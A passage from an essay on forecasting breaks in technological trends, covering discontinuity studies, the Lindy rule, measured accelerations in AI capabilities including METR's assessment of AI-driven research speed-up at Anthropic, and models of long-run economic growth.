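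Jumps were also concentrated in trends for product features, such as the size of ships or the height of buildings, where AI Impacts (2015) found an average of 4.6 per trend. The six trends that tracked a product's main performance averaged only 0.3, and none had a large jump. These trends may be smoother because people work steadily to improve the things they care about most, but six is a small sample.

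In 2020 the forecaster Nuño Sempere used a less selective sample in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and judged each one mainly from its Wikipedia article. Twelve of them (24%) seemed to have had a big discontinuity, and Sempere guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 8%. These judgments may have been generous, since an AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had investigated eight of the 50 and found discontinuities in only three, while Sempere had listed seven of the eight as plausibly big. The sample also has a milder form of the same selection, because Wikipedia's editors choose technologies that mattered.

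Both counts include sudden progress but not slowdowns, so none of these figures measures how often trends break in general. Egyptian builders raised the record for the tallest structure from 13 metres to 146.5 in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The first pyramid counts as a large robust jump, but the later halt doesn't count. The end of rising clock speeds in 2004 wouldn't count either.

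Grace reports that 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, which is closer to a slope change. In 14 of the 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which a material can conduct electricity without resistance rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should not assume that the old rate will resume.

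### Forecasting 53 technologies from past dates

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked a more useful question for forecasters, which is how wrong they would have been if they had simply extended the trend. Their model for the cost of a technology is a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + noise

Here *y* is the logarithm of the cost and μ is its average yearly change. Each year's shock stays in the cost permanently. Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and dozens of chemicals. At every possible past date, they estimated μ from the previous five yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

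If the shocks are independent, the average squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, based on *m* past changes, is

*K*²(τ + τ²/*m*)

where *K* is the standard deviation of the yearly noise. The first term comes from new shocks piling up. The second comes from misjudging μ, since an error in the slope does more damage every year. With noise of 10% a year and five past changes, the forecast is typically off by a factor of 1.4 after five years, 1.7 after ten and 2.7 after twenty. With sixteen past changes, the last figure falls to 2.0.

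The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Shocks tended to come in runs, with one good year following another, and the model fitted well once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this. They did not model breaks separately, so any breaks in the data count as part of the error. They conclude that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting hopeless.

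That reliability requires a wide forecast range. Solar panels cost $0.82 a watt in 2013, and Farmer and Lafond's method gives a central forecast of about $0.25 for 2025, in 2013 money, with a 95% range from about $0.05 to $1.27. Chinese factories were selling panels for roughly $0.07 a watt in 2025, adjusted for inflation. That price was within the range, but the range also included prices higher than in 2013.

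This sample probably contains too few breaks, whereas AI Impacts' contains too many. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power. They judged this from the full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had, so a technology whose trend broke badly enough could be excluded from the test. Nearly three-quarters of the remaining technologies were chemicals and metals. Much of the chemical data came from a book published in 1972, so those data ended just before the oil shock.

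Knowing more about the mechanism improved forecasts surprisingly little. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts that extended a cost trend over time with forecasts based on the relationship between cost and cumulative production, which was behind the fall in solar prices. The production-based forecasts were only slightly better. When one method was far off, the other usually was too, and in the same direction.

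### A rule that needs only the trend's age

Some trends are so poorly understood that a forecaster knows little beyond how long they have lasted. A popular rule says to expect such a trend to last about as long again. It is often called the Lindy effect, after a New York delicatessen where comedians gathered, and the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a version in 1993. For a trend that is seven years old, the chance that it ends within two years works out as follows:

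1. Call the trend's total lifetime *T*. The share of it that has already passed is 7/*T*.
2. Assume that today is a random moment in that lifetime, so this share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.
3. The trend ends within two years if *T* is less than 9, which means the share already passed is more than 7/9.
4. The chance of that is 1 − 7/9 = 2/9, or 22%.

In the same way, the chance that it lasts at least another seven years is 7/14, or one-half.

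The physicist Carlton Caves objects to step 2 in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). He agrees that half of all things in progress are in the first half of their lives. But this doesn't mean that something known to be seven years old has an even chance of reaching fourteen, because that depends on how long such things usually last. The rule is right only if lifetimes *T* have a density proportional to 1/*T*², so that half of the things that reach any given age go on to double it. Caves would use it only when nothing about the subject suggests a typical lifespan.

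Dogs, for example, have a typical lifespan. Caves found six dogs more than ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would die before reaching twice its age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets.

A better argument for the rule comes from *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023), which shows that something very like it holds if a trend has the same risk of ending every year but nobody knows what that risk is. Each year of survival is then evidence that the risk is low. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a version two centuries ago that treats every yearly risk from 0 to 100% as equally plausible at the start. After *n* years without a break, the chance of one in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). For a seven-year-old trend, that is 1/9 in the first year and, if it survives, 1/10 in the second, so the chance of a break within two years is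 1 − (8/9 × 9/10), or 20%.

The chance of a break changes if the risk grows as the trend ages, for instance because the trend is approaching a physical limit. If the risk rises in proportion to age, Ord's formula gives a trend about a (7/9)² chance of surviving from year seven to year nine, or about a 40% chance of breaking. If the risk rises exponentially, as the risk of death does in old age, the Lindy effect disappears.

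"Last about as long again" is also ambiguous. The 22% comes from assuming that the median remaining life equals the current age. If the mean remaining life equals the current age instead, the chance of a break within two years is again 40%. Ord points out that the two assumptions can't both be true, because the mean remaining life is infinite under the first.

### Applying the rule to AI

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, applied this rule to AI in May 2026. He was answering people who say AI progress must level off soon because all exponential growth eventually does. He thought they should either explain their model of what drives progress or admit that they are treating it as a mystery and use the rule. The trend was seven years old, counting from 2019, so under the rule it should last about another seven, with a 22% chance of ending within two.

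The rule is a good reply to someone who expects a trend to bend immediately. The UN repeatedly made that mistake in its fertility projections, as did the IEA in its solar scenarios. The rule puts the chance that a ten-year-old trend will break in the coming year at only 1 in 11.

The 22% is much less secure, because it depends on when the trend began, and Alexander admits that 2019 is a fairly arbitrary choice.

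| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance that it ends within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, when neural networks began winning image-recognition contests | 14 years | 13% |
| 2017, an earlier start that Alexander mentions | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 years | 22% |
| 2024, when models trained to reason step by step appeared | 2 years | 50% |

By this rule, someone who thinks progress sped up in 2024 should be the least confident that the current pace will last. The table gives the chance of any change in the trend, including a further acceleration, so the chance of a slowdown is smaller.

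AI progress is also probably not mysterious enough for the rule to apply. Alexander notes that forecasters who study data centres expect that companies can keep expanding computing power at the current rate for a few more years. Caves says that this kind of time scale should replace the rule. Alexander would probably agree, since the essay offers the rule only to people who distrust such forecasts.

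### AI forecasters that expect history to repeat itself

AI forecasters can also rely too much on past patterns. In 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch reviewed bad forecasts by agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* describes three in which the agent relied on a historical pattern after circumstances had changed.

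In one case, the agent had to estimate the chance that the European Union would amend its nuclear sanctions on Iran between mid-October and the end of 2025. The EU had amended them every two or three months that year, and the agent said 95%. But the September package had been a complete overhaul, timed to a legal deadline in October. The agent had found this in its research and noted that the overhaul might reduce the need for further action, yet it gave more weight to the pattern. The next amendment came in March 2026.

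In another case, the Argentine peso had fallen 6.5% in five days, and the agent gave an 85% chance that it would be down at least 8% by the end of the year. Six days later, an election result favored the government and the peso rallied. It ended about 5% down.

FutureSearch's writer says that this error is more common than its opposite but gives no error rate. The examples came from a search through failures, so they can't show how often the agents were right to trust a pattern. The third example was turnout in New York's 2025 election for mayor, in which about 2.2 million people voted. The agent had put the chance of reaching 1.3 million at 25% because no election for mayor since 2001 had drawn that many voters, although turnout in the primary had already matched that of recent general elections.

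## AI progress from 2010 to 2026: three reported accelerations

By Alexander's rule, the chance that AI progress keeps its pace depends on when that pace began, and researchers give different dates. The computing power used to train AI systems started growing faster around 2010. Scores on tests of ability started rising faster in 2024. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reports that the AI company Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast since late 2025, probably because AI now does much of the work. In each case, a forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been too low.

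### Training compute since 2010

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than elevenfold growth a year. Before 2012 it had doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's law.

Four years later, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues assembled a much larger set of 123 notable systems, in which compute doubled roughly every 20 months until about 2010 and every six months after that. Amodei and Hernandez had drawn their line through a few record-setting systems, so it depended heavily on the last of them, Go-playing programs that used unusually large amounts of compute. At their rate, compute would have doubled 30 more times between late 2017 and the spring of 2026, a billionfold increase. The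 largest training runs by then probably used around 10²⁷ operations, so the extrapolation is more than 100,000 times too high.

The slower estimate has held up. Epoch AI estimates that compute now grows by a factor of four to five each year, doubling every five or six months. Until 2010 researchers got more compute mainly because chips improved. Then they found that graphics chips suited neural networks and that bigger networks worked better, and companies began to spend more every year. The break was large, but it took about six years to detect by Amodei and Hernandez's dating, or twelve by Sevilla's, because nobody had been collecting the figures.

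### Two measures of ability

Compute is only an input. To measure what models can do, Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places models on one scale even if they took different tests. The method comes from the statistics of school exams:

chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the test, and *a* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time. Epoch finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

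METR uses human working time instead. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. If *t* is that time and *h* is the model's horizon, the fitted curve is

chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

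where *β* sets how quickly success falls off. With a horizon of two hours and *β* at 0.7, the model completes 73% of half-hour tasks and 27% of eight-hour ones.

The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks are self-contained, scored automatically, and mostly drawn from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people who set the times were new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours, not someone who knows the code. A model's success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed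 about a third and never completed another third.

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or a little over threefold a year.

### The speed-up of 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and the models learn to write long chains of intermediate steps before answering.

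Most break tests ask whether two lines fit the past better than one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, asked which curve would have forecast best. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics tests, and another built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The comparison, called an expanding-window test, works like this:

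1. Take the data up to a cutoff date, which for the ECI was June 2024.
2. Fit eight curves to them. The slowest is a straight line and the fastest is a hyperbola like the doomsday equation.
3. Measure how far each curve misses the later results, chiefly those of the next six months.
4. Move the cutoff forward by one observation and repeat.

On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up compared with a straight line from 2023 onward. The best forecasts came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, so both the level and the slope changed. But several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, and Epoch could not settle on a growth rate. Long forecasts depend heavily on which curve is chosen, because two straight lines and a hyperbola can agree for a year and then diverge.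 The two-line model also relied on hindsight, since in June 2024 there were no reasoning models to fit the second line to.

The WeirdML index showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not trained models for those conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect. The three measures that did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, as reinforcement learning requires. Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

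An earlier Epoch analysis fitted a single bend to the ECI and found that growth had nearly doubled, from about 8 points a year to about 15. It put the bend in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, so if that date is right, reasoning models can't have caused the acceleration.

The fitted date of April 2024 may be too early. The fit allows a change in slope but not a jump, so if scores jumped when reasoning models arrived, it would place the bend earlier than the jump. If scores jumped three points in September 2024 and growth rose from 8 to 15 points a year, the two fitted lines would cross 3/7 of a year earlier, in April. Non-reasoning models also kept improving at close to the old rate. In Epoch AI's data, the best one scored 128.8 in May 2024 and 135.8 the following February, a gain of about 9.5 points a year. This is weak evidence, since it covers nine months and each score is uncertain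 by several points, but it fits an acceleration from reasoning models better than a general one that spring.

"Reasoning models" is a loose name for several changes that came within a few months of each other. Developers did more reinforcement learning and let models use more compute on each answer. This raised the possibility that the speed-up was temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, calculated that horizons were now growing tenfold a year but expected a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of the compute budget. A company that uses 1% of its compute on a method can increase that amount fiftyfold by reallocating compute, but once the share reaches 50%, it can only double it once more. This is a good argument, with a cause and a rough date, and chip engineers could have made a similar one about voltage.

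### A plateau that had already been passed

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models. They found that its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, had already passed, on 6 June 2025. The curve's squared errors were about a twelfth of those of METR's exponential.

Much of that advantage comes from the choice of units. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so it measures errors as percentages, whereas this curve minimises errors in minutes. If the curve gives 50 minutes for a model whose horizon is 5, it is 45 minutes too high and wrong by a factor of ten. If it gives 182 minutes for a model whose horizon is 137, it is also 45 minutes too high, but that is only a third above the true value. A fit in minutes gives these errors equal weight, so the newest models determine its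 shape. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

As with Pearl and Reed's curve, the inflection point comes at half the ceiling. The best horizon in June 2025 was shorter than GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes that August, so the ceiling was below about four and a half hours. The paper's data ended with a model released on 19 November 2025. A month later, METR published a figure of about five hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.5. The paper is dated 9 February 2026, so a model had passed the simple curve's ceiling before the paper came out.

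They also proposed a more interesting model, in which ability is a product:

*h* = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the ability of the underlying model, and "reasoning" is what the new training adds. Each follows its own S-curve, with a fitted inflection point in November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The product of staggered S-curves can look like steady exponential growth, because one technology takes off as another levels off. Growth ends only when no new technology arrives. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattened.

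New models soon exceeded both forecasts. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, compared with about 6.4 hours if the old seven-month doubling had continued. METR's estimate was very rough, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because it had few tasks that long. Forecasters who expected rapid progress also underestimated it. By early March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considered a January forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year much too conservative. In May, METR added a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

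Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. Their key stated assumption was that there would be no further breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. But they gave reasoning its own ceiling, which they estimated from about a year of data. METR had warned that when only the left side of a curve is visible, small differences in the data lead to wildly different ceilings. Pearl and Reed had the same problem with the US census. The product model also has a weakness that Pearl would have recognised, which is that its defenders can add another S-curve after any missed forecast.

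### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The third reported acceleration has a different proposed mechanism, a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Its effects should appear first inside AI companies, so outsiders have little evidence of them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside examination published so far.

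METR sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal figures on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could also remove confidential material from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

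The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR compared AECI's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
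| METR's overall judgment for well-specified tasks | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The earlier period already includes the 2024 speed-up, so this acceleration is in addition to that one. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

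METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst gives a reason for caution about AI's share. The ECI sped up in 2024, at least 18 months before AI was much help to researchers, so progress can accelerate without AI speeding up research. Popst doubts that AI sped up anyone's research at these companies before the coding models of autumn 2025. That timing would fit METR's account, in which the faster period starts in October.

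Readers can't check the 80%, because the reasons for it are redacted. Anthropic's incentives are also little help in judging it, since fast progress impresses investors but brings the company closer to a threshold in its own safety policy, which is a doubling of the pace of progress because of AI. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said that exceeding 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

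In May, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a small staff survey and for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

### A jump or a new slope

In spring 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored far above its earlier models. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on public models alone, someone could argue that this was a one-time step and that the rate of progress had not changed. METR's graph also included unreleased models, which continued to improve after Mythos.

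A jump and a steeper slope can also occur together. dprkay (2026) redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier slope, also matched the points well. METR's line rises 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. Over the next year, a pure level shift would add about 15 points, dprkay's version about 25, and METR's 29. The last two are close, so only a pure level shift would change a forecast much. The unreleased models are evidence against a pure level shift, but there are only a few of them.

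Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total accelerated as Anthropic became a larger part of it. Growth in COVID-19 cases accelerated in the same way when a new variant took over.

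### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons:

1. Ability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so their growth rates add. Suppose each contributes 1 unit of growth a year, for a total of 2. To reach 4 with compute still contributing 1, algorithms must contribute 3. They have to improve three times as fast, or two and a half times if they contributed two-thirds of the growth to begin with.
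2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery goes with the square root of each. With no extra compute, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so just keeping the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough total is a tenfold speed-up.

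Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold, but this may not confirm the tenfold figure, because METR's earlier research found that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026, and says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. The tenfold figure also depends on every assumption in the three steps. For example, if labour matters more than experiments, the required speed-up is smaller.

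Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better models. Davidson finds the first link much stronger than expected. On the second, a doubled pace rules out the view that extra labour is nearly useless when compute for experiments is scarce, but compute could still become the bottleneck later. The METR report therefore shortens Davidson's estimate of the time until AI can do all AI research, but has less effect on the estimate of how fast progress would be after that.

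### A forecast of less than 4%

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, had built a model that included this loop. In August 2026 the group published the model's forecasts under several members' assumptions. The most aggressive forecast, which used Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November.

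The group now thinks METR's figures imply this. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would make the pace about 1.7 times the old one. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario many readers had thought far too fast. Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

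This was a different mistake from the one in the plateau paper. Ge and colleagues' model had no feedback loop, so only an outside breakthrough could keep progress going. The AI Futures model had the right kind of mechanism but made it too weak. Lifland and colleagues infer that each additional ECI point has recently sped up research more than the one before. They tried several explanations for the miss but reached no firm conclusion. In Castle and colleagues' terms, the forecasters included the driver of the break in their model but failed the last condition, because their forecast was not accurate enough and was too certain.

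How badly the forecasts failed depends on whether METR is right. If the true acceleration is 1.3 times, which would not surprise METR, AI's share would be 1.24 times, and Greenblatt's forecast was fine. Lifland and colleagues have nonetheless moved their forecasts much earlier. In August Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would be able to replace a company's human AI researchers before 2029, and the whole group now expects this in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They name METR's report as the main reason. Keeping only the runs of their model that reach 1.7 times in November gives a median of February 2027. Requiring the runs to also match their estimate for May, 1.2 times, pushes the date later. Simpler extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028. Economists' estimates of American productivity growth swung similarly when they relied heavily on the latest figures.

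### Longer tasks and matters of judgment

On 20 November METR published new measurements that used much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the earlier plot had shown the time horizon doubling every four months and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Those abilities have not shown the slowdown expected in *METR Time Horizons*, though that essay allowed until 2027 for it to appear.

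The update included tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised, and welcomed the move towards more open-ended tests.

These results matter for the loop because a researcher has to choose which problem to work on. It may take months to learn whether the choice was good, so reinforcement learning has little to reward. If models remain weak at choosing problems, people will still have to do it and could become the bottleneck as everything else speeds up. METR's assessment of Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

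### Whether the scale supports the claim

The claim that progress became "twice as fast" assumes that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has this property. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but nobody knows whether going from 130 to 140 on the ECI is as big an improvement as going from 140 to 150. If models score 100 one year, 110 the next and 130 the year after, the pace of progress seems to have doubled. Stretching the lower part of the scale until both steps are equal removes the acceleration without changing any model's rank. Measures in hours have the same problem, because going from one hour to two may be a larger or smaller gain than going from one week to two.

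The objection is sound and weakens any claim about how much progress has sped up, including the 1.9 and the 1.7. It doesn't affect the order in which models passed a given score, or the dates. If one company takes six months to get from 140 to 150 and another takes twelve, the first was twice as fast over that range however anyone stretches the scale. The objection also doesn't affect forecasts of a particular result. The simple S-curve of February 2026 had a ceiling of about four and a half hours, and models passed it. The AI Futures forecast is harder to score because it predicted a ratio of speeds.

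## Extrapolating economic growth through transformative AI

Economic output is measured in money, a familiar unit, and estimates of it go back thousands of years, whereas researchers disagree about what a point on an AI index is worth. Income per person in the United States has grown about 2% a year after inflation since 1870, which doubles it every 35 years. Some researchers think transformative AI could raise growth in total output to 30% a year. An economy growing that fast doubles every 2.6 years and is almost 14 times its original size after ten years, while one growing at 2% is 22% larger.

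For most of history income per person hardly grew, so the 2% trend is recent, and long-run growth has already had at least one very large break. Extending the trend may therefore be less cautious than it looks.

### The Malthusian economy

In 1798 the English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued that population growth would keep using up any gain in output. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, writes output in such an economy as

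*Y* = *A* × *p*^*α*

where *A* is the level of technology and *p* is the population. The exponent *α* is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed, so each extra farmer adds less food than the one before. Suppose *α* is 2/3 and a better plough raises *A* by 10%:

1. The same people now produce 10% more, so each has 10% more to live on.
2. More of their children survive. Farms get smaller, and income per person slips back.
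3. Income reaches its old level when the population has grown by 33% (1.1³ = 1.33). Total output is also 33% higher, and nobody is better off.

World population grew extremely slowly before 1800. According to the economist Gregory Clark's *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, it rose from perhaps 100,000 in 130,000 BC to 770 million by 1800, which implies an average of 2.005 surviving children per woman.

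England has the best records. Its income per person rose only 27% between 1250 and 1650, or about 0.06% a year, according to *The Malthusian Trap*. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) compares wages with population. Plagues halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose because each worker had more land. The population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630 wages and population were both almost the same as in 1300. If productivity had risen in between, the same population would have earned more. The paper therefore estimates that productivity growth was zero before 1600, 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860.

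Crafts and Mills (2009), in *From Malthus to Solow*, also date the change to the seventeenth century. Malthus described two checks on population. In the preventive check, people have fewer children when wages fall, and in the positive check, hardship raises the death rate. Crafts and Mills found in their English data that the preventive check broke down in the mid-1600s, and they saw no sign of the positive check. Yet real wages did not begin to rise lastingly until the end of the eighteenth century.

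Malthus could describe the old economy well because wages still behaved as they always had, even though the mechanism behind them had begun to change about 150 years earlier. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the flat wages of that period to rapid population growth. By their estimate of how much land mattered, 10% population growth over a decade lowers wages by about 5%, more than canceling a 2% gain in productivity. Galor (2024), in *Unified Growth Theory*, finds it ironic that the dynamics began to shift just as Malthus declared the trap permanent. In Galor's account, the final escape came when technology made education valuable and parents chose to have fewer children and school them for longer.

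Economists still dispute how strong the Malthusian trap was, as VoxEU's *Taking Malthus seriously* explains. Bouscasse and colleagues find that doubling incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade. After a plague, the population took more than a century to recover half its loss, so several generations could live well before wages fell back.

### Three curves through one record

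The simplest forecast ignores everything before about 1870 and extends the 2% annual growth since then. This method has predicted past growth very well. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones imagined a forecaster in 1929 who fitted a straight line to the logarithm of American income per person since 1880. Extended to 1987, the line would have missed by only about 5%, despite the Depression and a world war.

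History can also be read as a few eras of steady growth, each far faster than the last. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits a curve of this kind to estimates of world output. The figures here come from the May 2000 revision.

| Growth mode | Output doubles every | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
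| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

A new growth mode starts as a small, fast-growing part of the economy and becomes visible in total output only once it is large, much as a new COVID-19 variant did in total cases. If the next mode outpaces industry by about the same factor as earlier modes outpaced their predecessors, output will double roughly every two weeks. Hanson's *Testing My Growth Model* later restated this as a prediction that, within about a century, the economy will take less than five years to switch to doubling every month or faster.

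The prediction rests on very few transitions, and the model already fits poorly in some respects. Its doubling time of 6.3 years for industry means growth of almost 12% a year. Hanson explained that the world was still in the middle of a slow transition to that rate, but world growth has since stayed near 3%. If the industrial mode brings as much growth as earlier modes did, the next transition should have come in 1976 or 1996, before Hanson wrote. A simpler version of the model gives industry a more realistic doubling time of 15 years, but it needs an extra growth mode that Hanson finds hard to interpret.

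The remaining reading is a single accelerating curve, for which Kremer supplied a mechanism.

### More people, more ideas

Once someone has invented the wheel, everyone can use it, and the invention costs no more in a large population than in a small one. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so twice as many people come up with twice as many ideas. The feedback then follows in three steps:

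1. The growth rate of technology is *g* × *p*, where *g* is how inventive each person is.
2. In a Malthusian economy, population rises until income is back at its old level, so the growth rate of population is 1/(1 − *α*) times that of technology. In the example above, this is three times.
3. Putting these together, the growth rate of population is *g* × *p*/(1 − *α*), which is proportional to the population itself.

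Kremer's model, in which larger populations develop technology faster, gives the doomsday equation of 1960 an economic explanation. To test it, Kremer used the end of the last ice age, when rising seas cut several regions off from one another. The larger regions started with more people, so by 1500 they should have had better technology and denser populations.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
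|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 |

The larger the region, the more advanced its technology. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the people of Flinders Island died out. Kremer calculates that five regions would fall into this order by chance one time in 120. But the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate, and the equation fit the regions' population densities less well than their order. When Kremer set it to match the Old World, it gave the Americas a density of 0.056, less than a sixth of the estimate.

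Crafts and Mills found no evidence in England that a larger population sped up technology. This is weaker evidence against Kremer's theory than it sounds, because England could use ideas from elsewhere. Kremer himself notes that Belgium is rich because it can apply inventions from the whole world. The theory therefore applies to the world as a whole, for which the data are worst.

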